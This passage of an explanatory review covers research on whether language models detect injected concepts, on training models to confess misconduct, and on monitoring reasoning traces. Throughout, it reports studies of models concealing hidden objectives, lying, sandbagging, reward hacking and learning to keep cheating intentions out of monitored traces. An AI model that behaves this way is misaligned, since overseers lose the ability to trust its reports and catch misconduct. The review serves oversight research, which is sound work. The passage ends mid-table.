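The 20% excludes trials in which a model noticed something but named the wrong concept. Lindsey suspected that some of these detections were genuine. When he subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them, Opus 4.1 claimed to notice something at about the same rate, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern.

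### Mostly apples

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at many layers and strengths. The rates in the table are shares of coherent answers, averaged over strengths.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
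| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Detections claimed without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Both of Llama's best rates came from the same layer, so even there it named the right concept in only about 41% of the cases where it claimed to detect one. The grading was also generous. For example, "weather" counted as correct for "lightning" under the grader's instructions.

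Qwen gave 4,733 wrong names, and 3,542 of them were "apple", which was not among the 821 concepts. Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the wrong names and the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to a concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Even excluding "apple", the wrong names tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as if the models were falling back on typical nouns. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that a model can notice something unusual without identifying it.

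It is unclear why the models wrongly guessed "apple" so often. When asked to name a word, Qwen outputs "apple" with a probability of 97%, which might explain its guesses. But Llama's probability for "apple" on the same prompt is only 0.01%, and "apple" was still its most common wrong guess.

### Separating detecting from naming

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change naming without changing detection. In a priming experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept, such as "Bread". This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 percentage points, against 11.4 for detection. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since the word was now visible in the conversation and the model could repeat it. A more informative result is that the odd reply without an injection produced no claims of detection.

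In another experiment, the researchers stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, so that it wrote its answer without interference. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection had been in the later layers. This suggests that Qwen gave many correct names because steering during the answer pushed it towards talking about the concept. The explanation works less well for layers 20 to 40, where detection was strongest, because stopping the injection there did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept.

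The timing of the answers also fits the idea that detection and naming are separate processes. Qwen often reported a detection in its first token. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct names came after an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern with an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, people can notice that something unusual has happened in their own thinking but then make up an explanation of what it was. The comparison is only about the overall pattern, so the mechanism in models need not resemble the one in people.

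### How much the alarm is worth

Even if a model mostly names the wrong concept, an overseer might still use its "yes" as an alarm. The alarm's value depends heavily on its false-positive rate, which a few dozen trials without a planted concept can't establish. If Qwen's true rate were 9.5%, it would still have a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 30 such trials. The rate that would give the same 5% chance is 5.8% for Llama's 50 trials and about 3% for the 100 trials in Lindsey's study.

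Suppose someone tampers with one conversation in 100 and Qwen notices 53.9% of the injections. An alarm would then mean a 5% chance of tampering if the false-positive rate is 9.5%, or an 84% chance if it is 0.1%. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with both rates.

Injection also makes models say yes to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that a researcher could give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it felt this. At layer 30 and the highest strength, the injected model said yes 29% of the time. It also said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers to a similar question about whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, a question it always answered no to without an injection. At the layers with the strongest effect, Qwen said yes to these questions less often than it said it detected an injected thought, so a bias towards "yes" probably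 explains only part of its detection reports. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

This bias is a serious problem for a claim about introspection but matters less for an alarm, because even a "yes" to the question about the cow would be evidence of an injection, though weaker evidence. An overseer needs to know whether anything else also produces a "yes".

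Unusual text can make a model report an injection that didn't happen. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its activations were left alone. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. An alarm that stayed silent on 50 copies of a plain prompt could therefore go off on strange but harmless conversations. An overseer would need to measure false positives on the kinds of text the model processes in use, including unusual text.

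The wording of the question also matters, and its effect differs between models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a document to the prompt arguing that language models can introspect. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance.

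Even the labels on the answer options can greatly change how often a model reports an injection that didn't happen. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, models pick which of ten positions contains the injection, or answer "none". On trials with no injection, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly picked a position about 3% of the time when the options were letters in alphabetical order, and about 87% of the time when they were digits in shuffled order. An overseer would therefore have to fix the exact wording, including the labels, and test the alarm with that wording.

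### What happens inside the model

Two studies from 2026 traced how an injection leads to a report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used a trained approximation of the model's layers to break the layers' activity down into *features*, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. A group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering "no" and is most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". No small set of these earlier features is essential, because each contributes only a little evidence.

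When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test naming alone, they started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. In this test, resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting and naming therefore rely on largely different parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour.

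The mechanism also can't depend only on whether a vector points in a "yes" direction. For some pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the two vectors and then the same difference with its sign reversed. In 23.3% of pairs, both of these opposite vectors triggered a detection.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looks at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In three small models, 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. To separate the two roles, the researchers combined gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router-head outputs from a run with the injection elsewhere. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and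 the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

Macar and colleagues found that attention mattered little in their model, but their task was different. An injection at a single token has to reach the end of the prompt before the model can report it, and attention carries it there. The single-token results also come from favourable conditions, since the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

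### Signals that disappear before the answer

A "no" is weak evidence that there was no injection. Even at the best layer, Qwen misses nearly half of all injections, so a "no" only cuts the odds of an injection by about half. But the activations often contain a signal that doesn't appear in the answer. Researchers can look for it with a *logit lens*, which uses the model's final step to turn an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities.

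Lederman and Mahowald found that even when the models denied detecting anything, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. It fell again in the late layers. On unrelated questions with the answer "no", injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the signal. Theia Vogel had already described this kind of late-layer suppression in a 32-billion-parameter model in a blog post, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. An overseer with access to activations could read the middle layers instead of relying on the answer, but would have to measure the false-positive rate of that method separately.

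Some of the suppression seems to come from training models to refuse requests. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A reported detection from the modified model is not necessarily better evidence of an injection than one from the original. The modified model's reports have a likelihood ratio of about 9, while the original's would have a ratio of about 11 if its true false-positive rate were 1%.

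The ability to detect an injected concept also seems to come from training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed a detection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was an injection. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one only after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues also improved Gemma's reports by training a single vector that they added to its activations all the time. On concepts outside the training set, detection rose by 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 55, with no false positives. The poor naming in the earlier experiments can therefore be improved.

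### Does any of the content get through?

The best evidence that models retain the content of an injection comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance, so the model could later detect the injection only through what it had stored while processing that text. They then showed it a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked which one they had injected.

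The logit lens, applied shortly before the final layer, recovered up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, slightly more than it takes to narrow nine options down to three. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Across 24 versions of the prompt, those that improved detection also tended to improve identification, which suggests that the two rely on a shared ability. However, two larger models showed no significant link.

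Lederman and Mahowald reply that this experiment shows only that the effects of steering persist. A trace of "death" in the stored activations can make the matching number on a list more likely without the model recognising that the concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also note that the most information about the concept came from a prompt on which detection was no better than chance, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and identifying the concept are separate abilities.

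An overseer could use such a trace without settling this dispute. When asking open questions, the overseer could take "apple" to mean only that the concept is unknown, and treat a more specific answer such as "volcanoes" as a lead to check.

A model that names the wrong concept may also be correctly reporting something else in its internal state. Laserson's *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers forced Claude to name an injected thought when none had been injected. Claude said "elephant", the most prominent concept in a set of internal representations called J-space. When the researchers overwrote "elephant" with "lightning", Claude said "lightning". Claude's answer was false as a report of an injection, but it depended on what was in J-space at that moment.

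### From planted to natural states

An overseer who runs a model usually has better ways to tell whether someone is steering it than asking it. It matters more whether models can also notice states that arise on their own, such as an intention to deceive.

Planted concepts may be easier to notice than natural ones, because researchers choose the layer and strength that work best and the concept has nothing to do with the conversation. Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognising whether an internal state is consistent with its context. An intention to deceive that grows out of the task would fit its context, so a mechanism that responds to mismatches might not detect it. The prompt also tells the model to look for an injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of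 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report internal states that arise during normal processing. Some models send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. One task was to name the expert that layer 17 had ranked highest for a given word. The choice of expert doesn't show in the text, but researchers can look it up. The models learned to report such states without losing other abilities. Training models to report an intention to deceive would be harder, because researchers have no comparable record of the right answer.

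## Training models to admit misconduct

Researchers can have a model do something wrong and keep a record of what it did, although they can't look up its intentions. They can then train the model to admit such acts when asked, and test whether it also admits things the training didn't cover. Three groups tried versions of this in 2025.

### Three training methods

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced *self-report fine-tuning* in *Spilling the Beans*. They generated 385 high-school questions and used each in two short conversations, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Li and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate everything the assistant says in these 770 conversations, so it learned both to give wrong answers and to admit them. On new questions, it answered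 falsely 39% of the time, and 96% of its reports on whether an answer was true were correct.

The researchers tested the trained model on four long tasks. In half of the runs, the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) gave the model a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, the model booked flights for a group of visitors, and its hidden objective was to choose American Airlines even though those flights cost far more. After each run, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They knew the right answer because they had written the prompts.

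The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The trained model reached an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. It made false admissions in 0–1% of the trials without a hidden objective. Together, these figures imply that it missed about 3% or 4% of the hidden objectives. When asked for specifics, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

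*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds training examples from about 10,000 system prompts that push a model to deceive users. One prompt tells a car-repair adviser to play down dangerous faults. In half of the examples, the user asks whether the model has deceptive goals, and the model admits what the prompt told it to do. In the other half, the model has already misled the user and admits this when asked.

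Wang and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including one where the model had learned to deny a hidden goal and another where it had learned to solve mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. To show that a false answer was a lie, they either checked that the model answered correctly without the pressure to lie or gave a judge model the facts that the tested model was concealing. Training raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%, the best result.

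Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its attempts at tasks. After the model answered, they asked it for a *confession* that listed what a good answer should have achieved, stated whether its answer did so, and mentioned any uncertainties. A judge model without an answer key rewarded the confession for accuracy. In the tests, a different judge used a definition of one kind of bad behaviour to check whether the confession admitted it.

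Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a newer version of this training. When the model had behaved well, it rarely said it had misbehaved, even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. But admissions became rarer on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately scoring badly. In most of the cases where the model didn't confess to sandbagging, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

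### Why the confession has its own reward

Joglekar and colleagues wanted confessions to reveal *reward hacking*, which is earning reward through a flaw in the task's scoring instead of doing the task. A model that cheats to pass a programming test keeps the reward for passing even if it confesses, and earns a second reward for confessing accurately.

An example adapted from Barak and colleagues shows what would happen otherwise. A model has a 10% chance of passing a hard programming test honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. The judge accepts an accurate confession 80% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. Passing the test and satisfying the judge are each worth 1 point. The table gives the expected reward for each strategy.

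| Strategy | Separate rewards | Admitting a cheat forfeits the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Try honestly and report accurately | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheat and admit it | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Cheat and deny it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With separate rewards for the task and the confession, training favours cheating and admitting it. This doesn't reduce cheating, but the overseer learns about it. If the model loses its task reward when it admits cheating, it earns the most reward by cheating and denying it. It would then deny cheating whether or not it had cheated, so the overseer would learn nothing from a denial. If the judge rejected every false denial, honest work would become the best strategy in this second case, but a developer with such a judge would hardly need confessions.

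The argument depends on honest confessions convincing the judge more easily than lies do. Joglekar and colleagues tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and it learned to add "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. Barak and colleagues explain that a judge can easily verify a miscount once the confession points it out.

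Li et al. and Wang et al. trained their models to imitate examples, so the models had no task reward to lose by admitting misconduct. The problem could still arise later if a developer used a model's admissions, or a lie detector's readings, to decide what to reward.

### Not knowing, denying and admitting too much

A model may fail to admit misconduct because it doesn't know it misbehaved. Barak and colleagues report that confessions fail more often when a model breaks a rule through confusion than when it does so intentionally. Honesty training can't supply the missing knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. They trained it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, and it mostly stopped admitting hidden objectives in later tests. Training it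 to call them true instead restored most of the benefit. Honesty training seems to teach a model to say what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

A model may also deny misconduct when it has the information to report it. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, even though the objective was in its prompt and it achieved it in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. Such denials may be limited to one context. Wang and colleagues quoted their models' statements back to them in a separate conversation and asked whether the statements were false. Although the researchers had trained three of the five models to lie, the answers had an average AUROC of 0.82 even without honesty training. With the best honesty training and prompt, this rose to 0.88. An overseer who gets a denial could therefore show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model.

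Finally, a model may admit to something it didn't do. Wang and colleagues had the password-locked mathematics model continue a conversation by writing the user's next message. In that role, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called its correct solutions wrong 40% of the time. Asking for details can help expose invented admissions. Li and colleagues asked each set of questions ten times and counted a detail only if it appeared in at least half of the runs. This filters out details the model invents at random, but not a false story it tells every time.

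### What an admission or a denial is worth

An admission and a denial have separate likelihood ratios. The ratio for a denial is the share of guilty cases in which the model denies misconduct divided by the share of innocent cases in which it does.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) measured true-positive and false-positive rates on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented flaws in a scoring system and deny doing so. To review each reply, they added an "honest persona", a small set of extra weights switched on only after the model had replied. For comparison, they gave the same replies to an ordinary Llama model that had no information about the flaws. The table gives likelihood ratios calculated from their results and those of the earlier studies.

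| Source of the report | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | An admission multiplies the odds by | A denial divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, trained model | about 97% | up to 1% | at least 97 | about 30 |
| Dietz and colleagues, honest persona | 96.6% | 4.7% | 21 | 28 |
| Dietz and colleagues, ordinary Llama as reviewer | 46.1% | 1.7% | 27 | 1.8 |
| Dietz and colleagues, model trained to deny | 0% | 0% | no admissions | 1 |
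| Wang and colleagues, mathematics solutions | 77% | 40% | 1.9 | 2.6 |

A flag from the ordinary Llama model is stronger evidence of reward hacking than a flag from the honest persona, because the ordinary model rarely flags clean replies. But when it passes a reply, the odds of hacking fall by less than half, because it misses more than half of the cases. Similarly, if a model rarely accuses itself falsely but often conceals what it did, its denial is weak evidence that it behaved well. For the mathematics solutions, neither an admission nor a denial is strong evidence, though a denial is slightly stronger.

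When misconduct is rare, a denial can look more reassuring than it is. If one reply in 100 involves reward hacking, a denial from the honest persona reduces the probability of reward hacking to about 1 in 2,800. A denial from the model trained to deny leaves it at 1 in 100, which still looks low. An admission from the honest persona raises the probability only to about 17%, so an overseer would still need to check it.

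Training can also change these rates. A model with something to hide has a reason to withhold admissions but usually not to invent them, so its denials are likely to become less reliable before its admissions do. Rewarding confessions could make admissions less reliable too. Gabriel Wu, who worked on the OpenAI study, said that its judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and that on some tests the trained model became slightly more likely to admit behaviour that hadn't occurred.

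### From factual errors to hidden objectives

Li and colleagues' method has to work across a large *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in training and those in use. The training conversations have two turns and concern school facts, while the test tasks take 20 to 150 turns and involve secret instructions. GPT-4.1 already admitted nearly all its wrong answers to school questions before the training, so practice at admitting errors can't by itself explain the improvement.

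When Li and colleagues trained the model on the admissions without the wrong answers, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives, and detection fell sharply on two tasks. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered the accuracy of its later reports about those answers from 99% to 72%. This suggests that the method works by first making the model less honest about school questions and then correcting that dishonesty.

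Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested in 2026 whether training a model to admit its own mistakes works as well as training it to admit supplied errors, which are wrong answers that it never gave. They trained one version of GPT-4.1 on each. The supplied-error version admitted hidden objectives far more often. When the prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, this version called wrong answers wrong 48 percentage points more often than it called right answers wrong, compared with 5 points for the natural-error version. But it also gave wrong answers 48% of the time on factual questions that the original model could answer, compared with 11% for the natural-error version. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the supplied-error version is suitable for auditing but not for a model that people will use.

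Honesty carried over further when the model was trained to admit supplied errors than when it was trained to admit its natural mistakes. One explanation is that a model believes its natural mistakes, so admitting them doesn't teach it to report what it believes. Chaurasia and colleagues compared natural mistakes the model made often with ones it made only occasionally, and found almost no difference in how far the honesty carried over. Belief may still matter, since the model never gave the supplied errors as answers, but the reason for their advantage remains unclear. The results come from one model and mostly from single training runs.

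Weaker obedience to the system prompt may also explain some of GPT-4.1's admissions of hidden objectives, since the prompt told it to keep the objective secret. After Li and colleagues' training, the model followed system prompts that conflicted with the user's instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. But the trained model was not simply ready to name any objective. When the prompt supplied an innocent cover story in a further test, the model revealed as much of the real objective as before in three of four tasks.

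All of these objectives were in the prompt, where the model could read them. An objective acquired in training is harder to report, because the model may pursue it without being able to describe it. Wang and colleagues' model with a trained hidden goal is closer to this case. Honesty training raised its rate of honest answers to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting, but their methods made less progress here than in their other settings.

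### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, who worked on Wang and colleagues' study, has argued that the three papers support different conclusions. He accepts that correcting a model's lies in one setting can make it more honest in others, but only if the model would otherwise have lied in the training examples. He thinks no one has yet clearly succeeded in creating a separate output channel that stays honest when the assistant lies. Wang and colleagues tried this by reserving special tags for honest statements. The model still lied inside the tags, and the method was no better than training the assistant itself to be honest.

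Marks doubts that the OpenAI results show improved honesty, because neither the training nor the tests clearly gave the model a reason to lie in its confession. He thinks the training probably made confessions more thorough, which is useful but doesn't show that a model would confess when it had a reason not to.

Boaz Barak and Wu partly agreed. Wu reported that they found no deliberate omissions in confessions even before training. He accepted that thoroughness might explain the gains but did not rule out greater honesty. They also pointed out that the test judge asked different questions from the training judge, so the model had not simply learned to please its grader. Barak and colleagues' later comparison fits Marks's reading fairly well, because the main change was from "unsure" to a clear admission of failure.

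Wu's strongest counterexample was the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to cheat on its own and also learned to confess. Marks replied that the experiment needed a comparison with a model that learned the same cheat without confession training. He expected that model's confessions to stay as accurate or improve, while Barak expected their accuracy not to change. Nobody had run the comparison at the time of their exchange.

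### New kinds of misconduct

Dietz and colleagues' honest persona comes closer to the separate channel that Marks had in mind. One version, trained without any examples about reward hacking or related topics such as sycophancy, still flagged 96.3% of the replies that exploited the invented flaws and passed 95.6% of the others. Wang and colleagues had much less success with a similar model, but they asked it open questions about its goals, which may be harder than reviewing a particular reply.

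The model that Dietz and colleagues audited had learned its misconduct in an experiment, but in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that give false answers because of their developers' ordinary training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. Training the models on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get true answers about censored ones, although no method removed all false answers. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

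Training a model to report instructed misconduct can also carry over to misconduct that nobody requested. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to report covert acts they had been told to commit, and the models also reported some that they chose themselves.

Training a model to detect lies has so far generalized less well. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On new kinds of cases, these detectors were barely better than models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them. An overseer considering such training should first test whether prompting a larger model works as well.

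## Reasoning traces that leave things out

Many models write out their reasoning in a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. The trace is part of the model's work, unlike a confession, which the model writes afterwards for an overseer. The model predicts each token from the text so far, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. An overseer who reads the trace may therefore learn of a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. OpenAI already monitors its models this way. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first scan a model's activations, and reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use.

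*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a trace as *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the reasoning that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies in behaviour. For instance, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers cut traces short, insert mistakes or paraphrase them.

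### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness checks for omissions. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran this test on two models in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press article, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

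A trace that doesn't mention a hint is therefore only weak evidence that the answer didn't depend on one. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a hint, and the model mentions the hint in those answers at Claude's rate and never in the others. When a trace mentions no hint, the chance that the answer depended on one falls only from 50% to 43%.

An overseer can't simply correct for the omissions, because their rate varies too much. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 60% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion but none that imitated a flaw in the scoring. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that such rates also change with small details in how the hint appears.

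When a model seems to have left a hint out of its reasoning, it may sometimes have reached the hinted answer by chance. METR gave 198 multiple-choice science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the second attempt had included hints, a researcher could have mistaken these 16 changes for unmentioned use of the hints. Anthropic's later study corrected for random guessing among all the options, but METR notes that a model may first rule out some of them, which makes a lucky guess more likely.

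Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that the hint test confuses incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Even if these traces are faithful explanations, an overseer who needed to know about the hint would not have learned about it from them.

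### When a model needs the trace

METR instead asked whether a reader can tell from the trace that a model used a hint, even if the model never admits it. Its researchers suspected that this depends on how hard the hint is to use. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, but if the hint is a long calculation, the model may have to work through it in the trace, where a reader can see the steps.

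METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B competition mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers that would be hard to guess. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so if the model answered correctly when given a hint, which METR calls a clue, the answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from the bare answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve. To measure how hard a clue was, METR asked the model to solve it without writing a reasoning trace and recorded the probability the model gave to the right number. METR counted a clue as needing the trace if that probability was 1% or less.

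METR also used a looser standard of faithfulness, under which a trace passes if it shows every step from the clue to the answer, even if it never mentions the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, wonders what 16 plus 7 makes, and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows the steps, although the story about the dream is false. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed the trace to work out the clue, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

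To test detection, METR gave OpenAI's o3 the mathematics problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a run used a clue by about 26, and a pass divides them by about 140. If one run in 100 used a clue, a flagged run would have only a 21% chance of having used one.

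Detection averaged 99% even for clues that the models could use without writing out any reasoning. The likely reason is that solving a competition problem honestly takes visible work, so a correct answer without a sound argument looks suspicious. This wouldn't help with tasks that can be done honestly without written work either. METR accepts that some behaviour may leave nothing to detect in the trace, such as taking an applicant's protected characteristics into account when reviewing a CV, or giving flattering answers.

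The detection rates also come from favourable conditions. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use clues. The runs without a clue used easier problems and different prompts, and the detector may have relied on those differences. Expert testers spent 119 hours writing prompts meant to make the models hide their use of clues. The prompts lowered faithfulness on easy clues but not on hard ones, and the detector still caught the runs. METR cautions that training might make models better at hiding their use of clues than prompting did.

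### Faithful or informative

Anthropic's and METR's results are compatible because Anthropic measured how often a trace names a particular influence, while METR measured what a reader could infer from the whole trace. The dream story, for example, is false as an explanation but still reveals the clue.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from evidence such as its reasoning trace. A trace can fail to support that prediction because the information is missing or because the monitor can't understand it. The trace doesn't have to include every step, though. A model doing long multiplication may skip 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows the answer can still follow the reasoning.

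OpenAI measures monitorability with g-mean², which is the true-positive rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.96.

The score can fall for reasons unrelated to the trace. In some of OpenAI's tests, a model answers each question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without. A hint with no effect will appear to have one about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that didn't exist. In one test, of deliberate underperformance, monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to find questions where the hint clearly matters, and use the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few valid questions remained late in the run to report a score, so the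 apparent fall was probably noise.

### Training that changes the trace

A developer might want to penalise a model when its trace reveals an intention to cheat. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The model learned to keep its intention out of the trace but continued to cheat at a significant rate. As with the invented misconduct probe, training favoured cheating that the monitor missed. METR asks whether this would also happen with complex behaviour that a model can't carry out without a trace.

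Jacob Drori and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) that traces can become less revealing even when training rewards only the output. The same weights produce both, so a pattern learned for outputs can carry over to traces. The output also depends on the trace before it, so if innocent-looking traces tend to lead to innocent-looking outputs, rewarding those outputs makes both more common.

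Developers have also graded traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that some of its automated graders had also seen traces, in 1.5% of episodes in the affected training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that this was unlikely to have done substantial damage, because seeing the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and monitorability stayed fairly constant.

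Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader penalized it only in those traces. The model could learn to stop mentioning it, and the developer would lose the evidence it most wanted while the monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research estimates that there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

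### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, models seemed to have little control over their reasoning traces. Researchers asked them to follow instructions about the trace itself, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in traces of 10,000 characters. Reinforcement learning reduced this control in the models the researchers studied.

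OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and describes a large change within six months. Some of the tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
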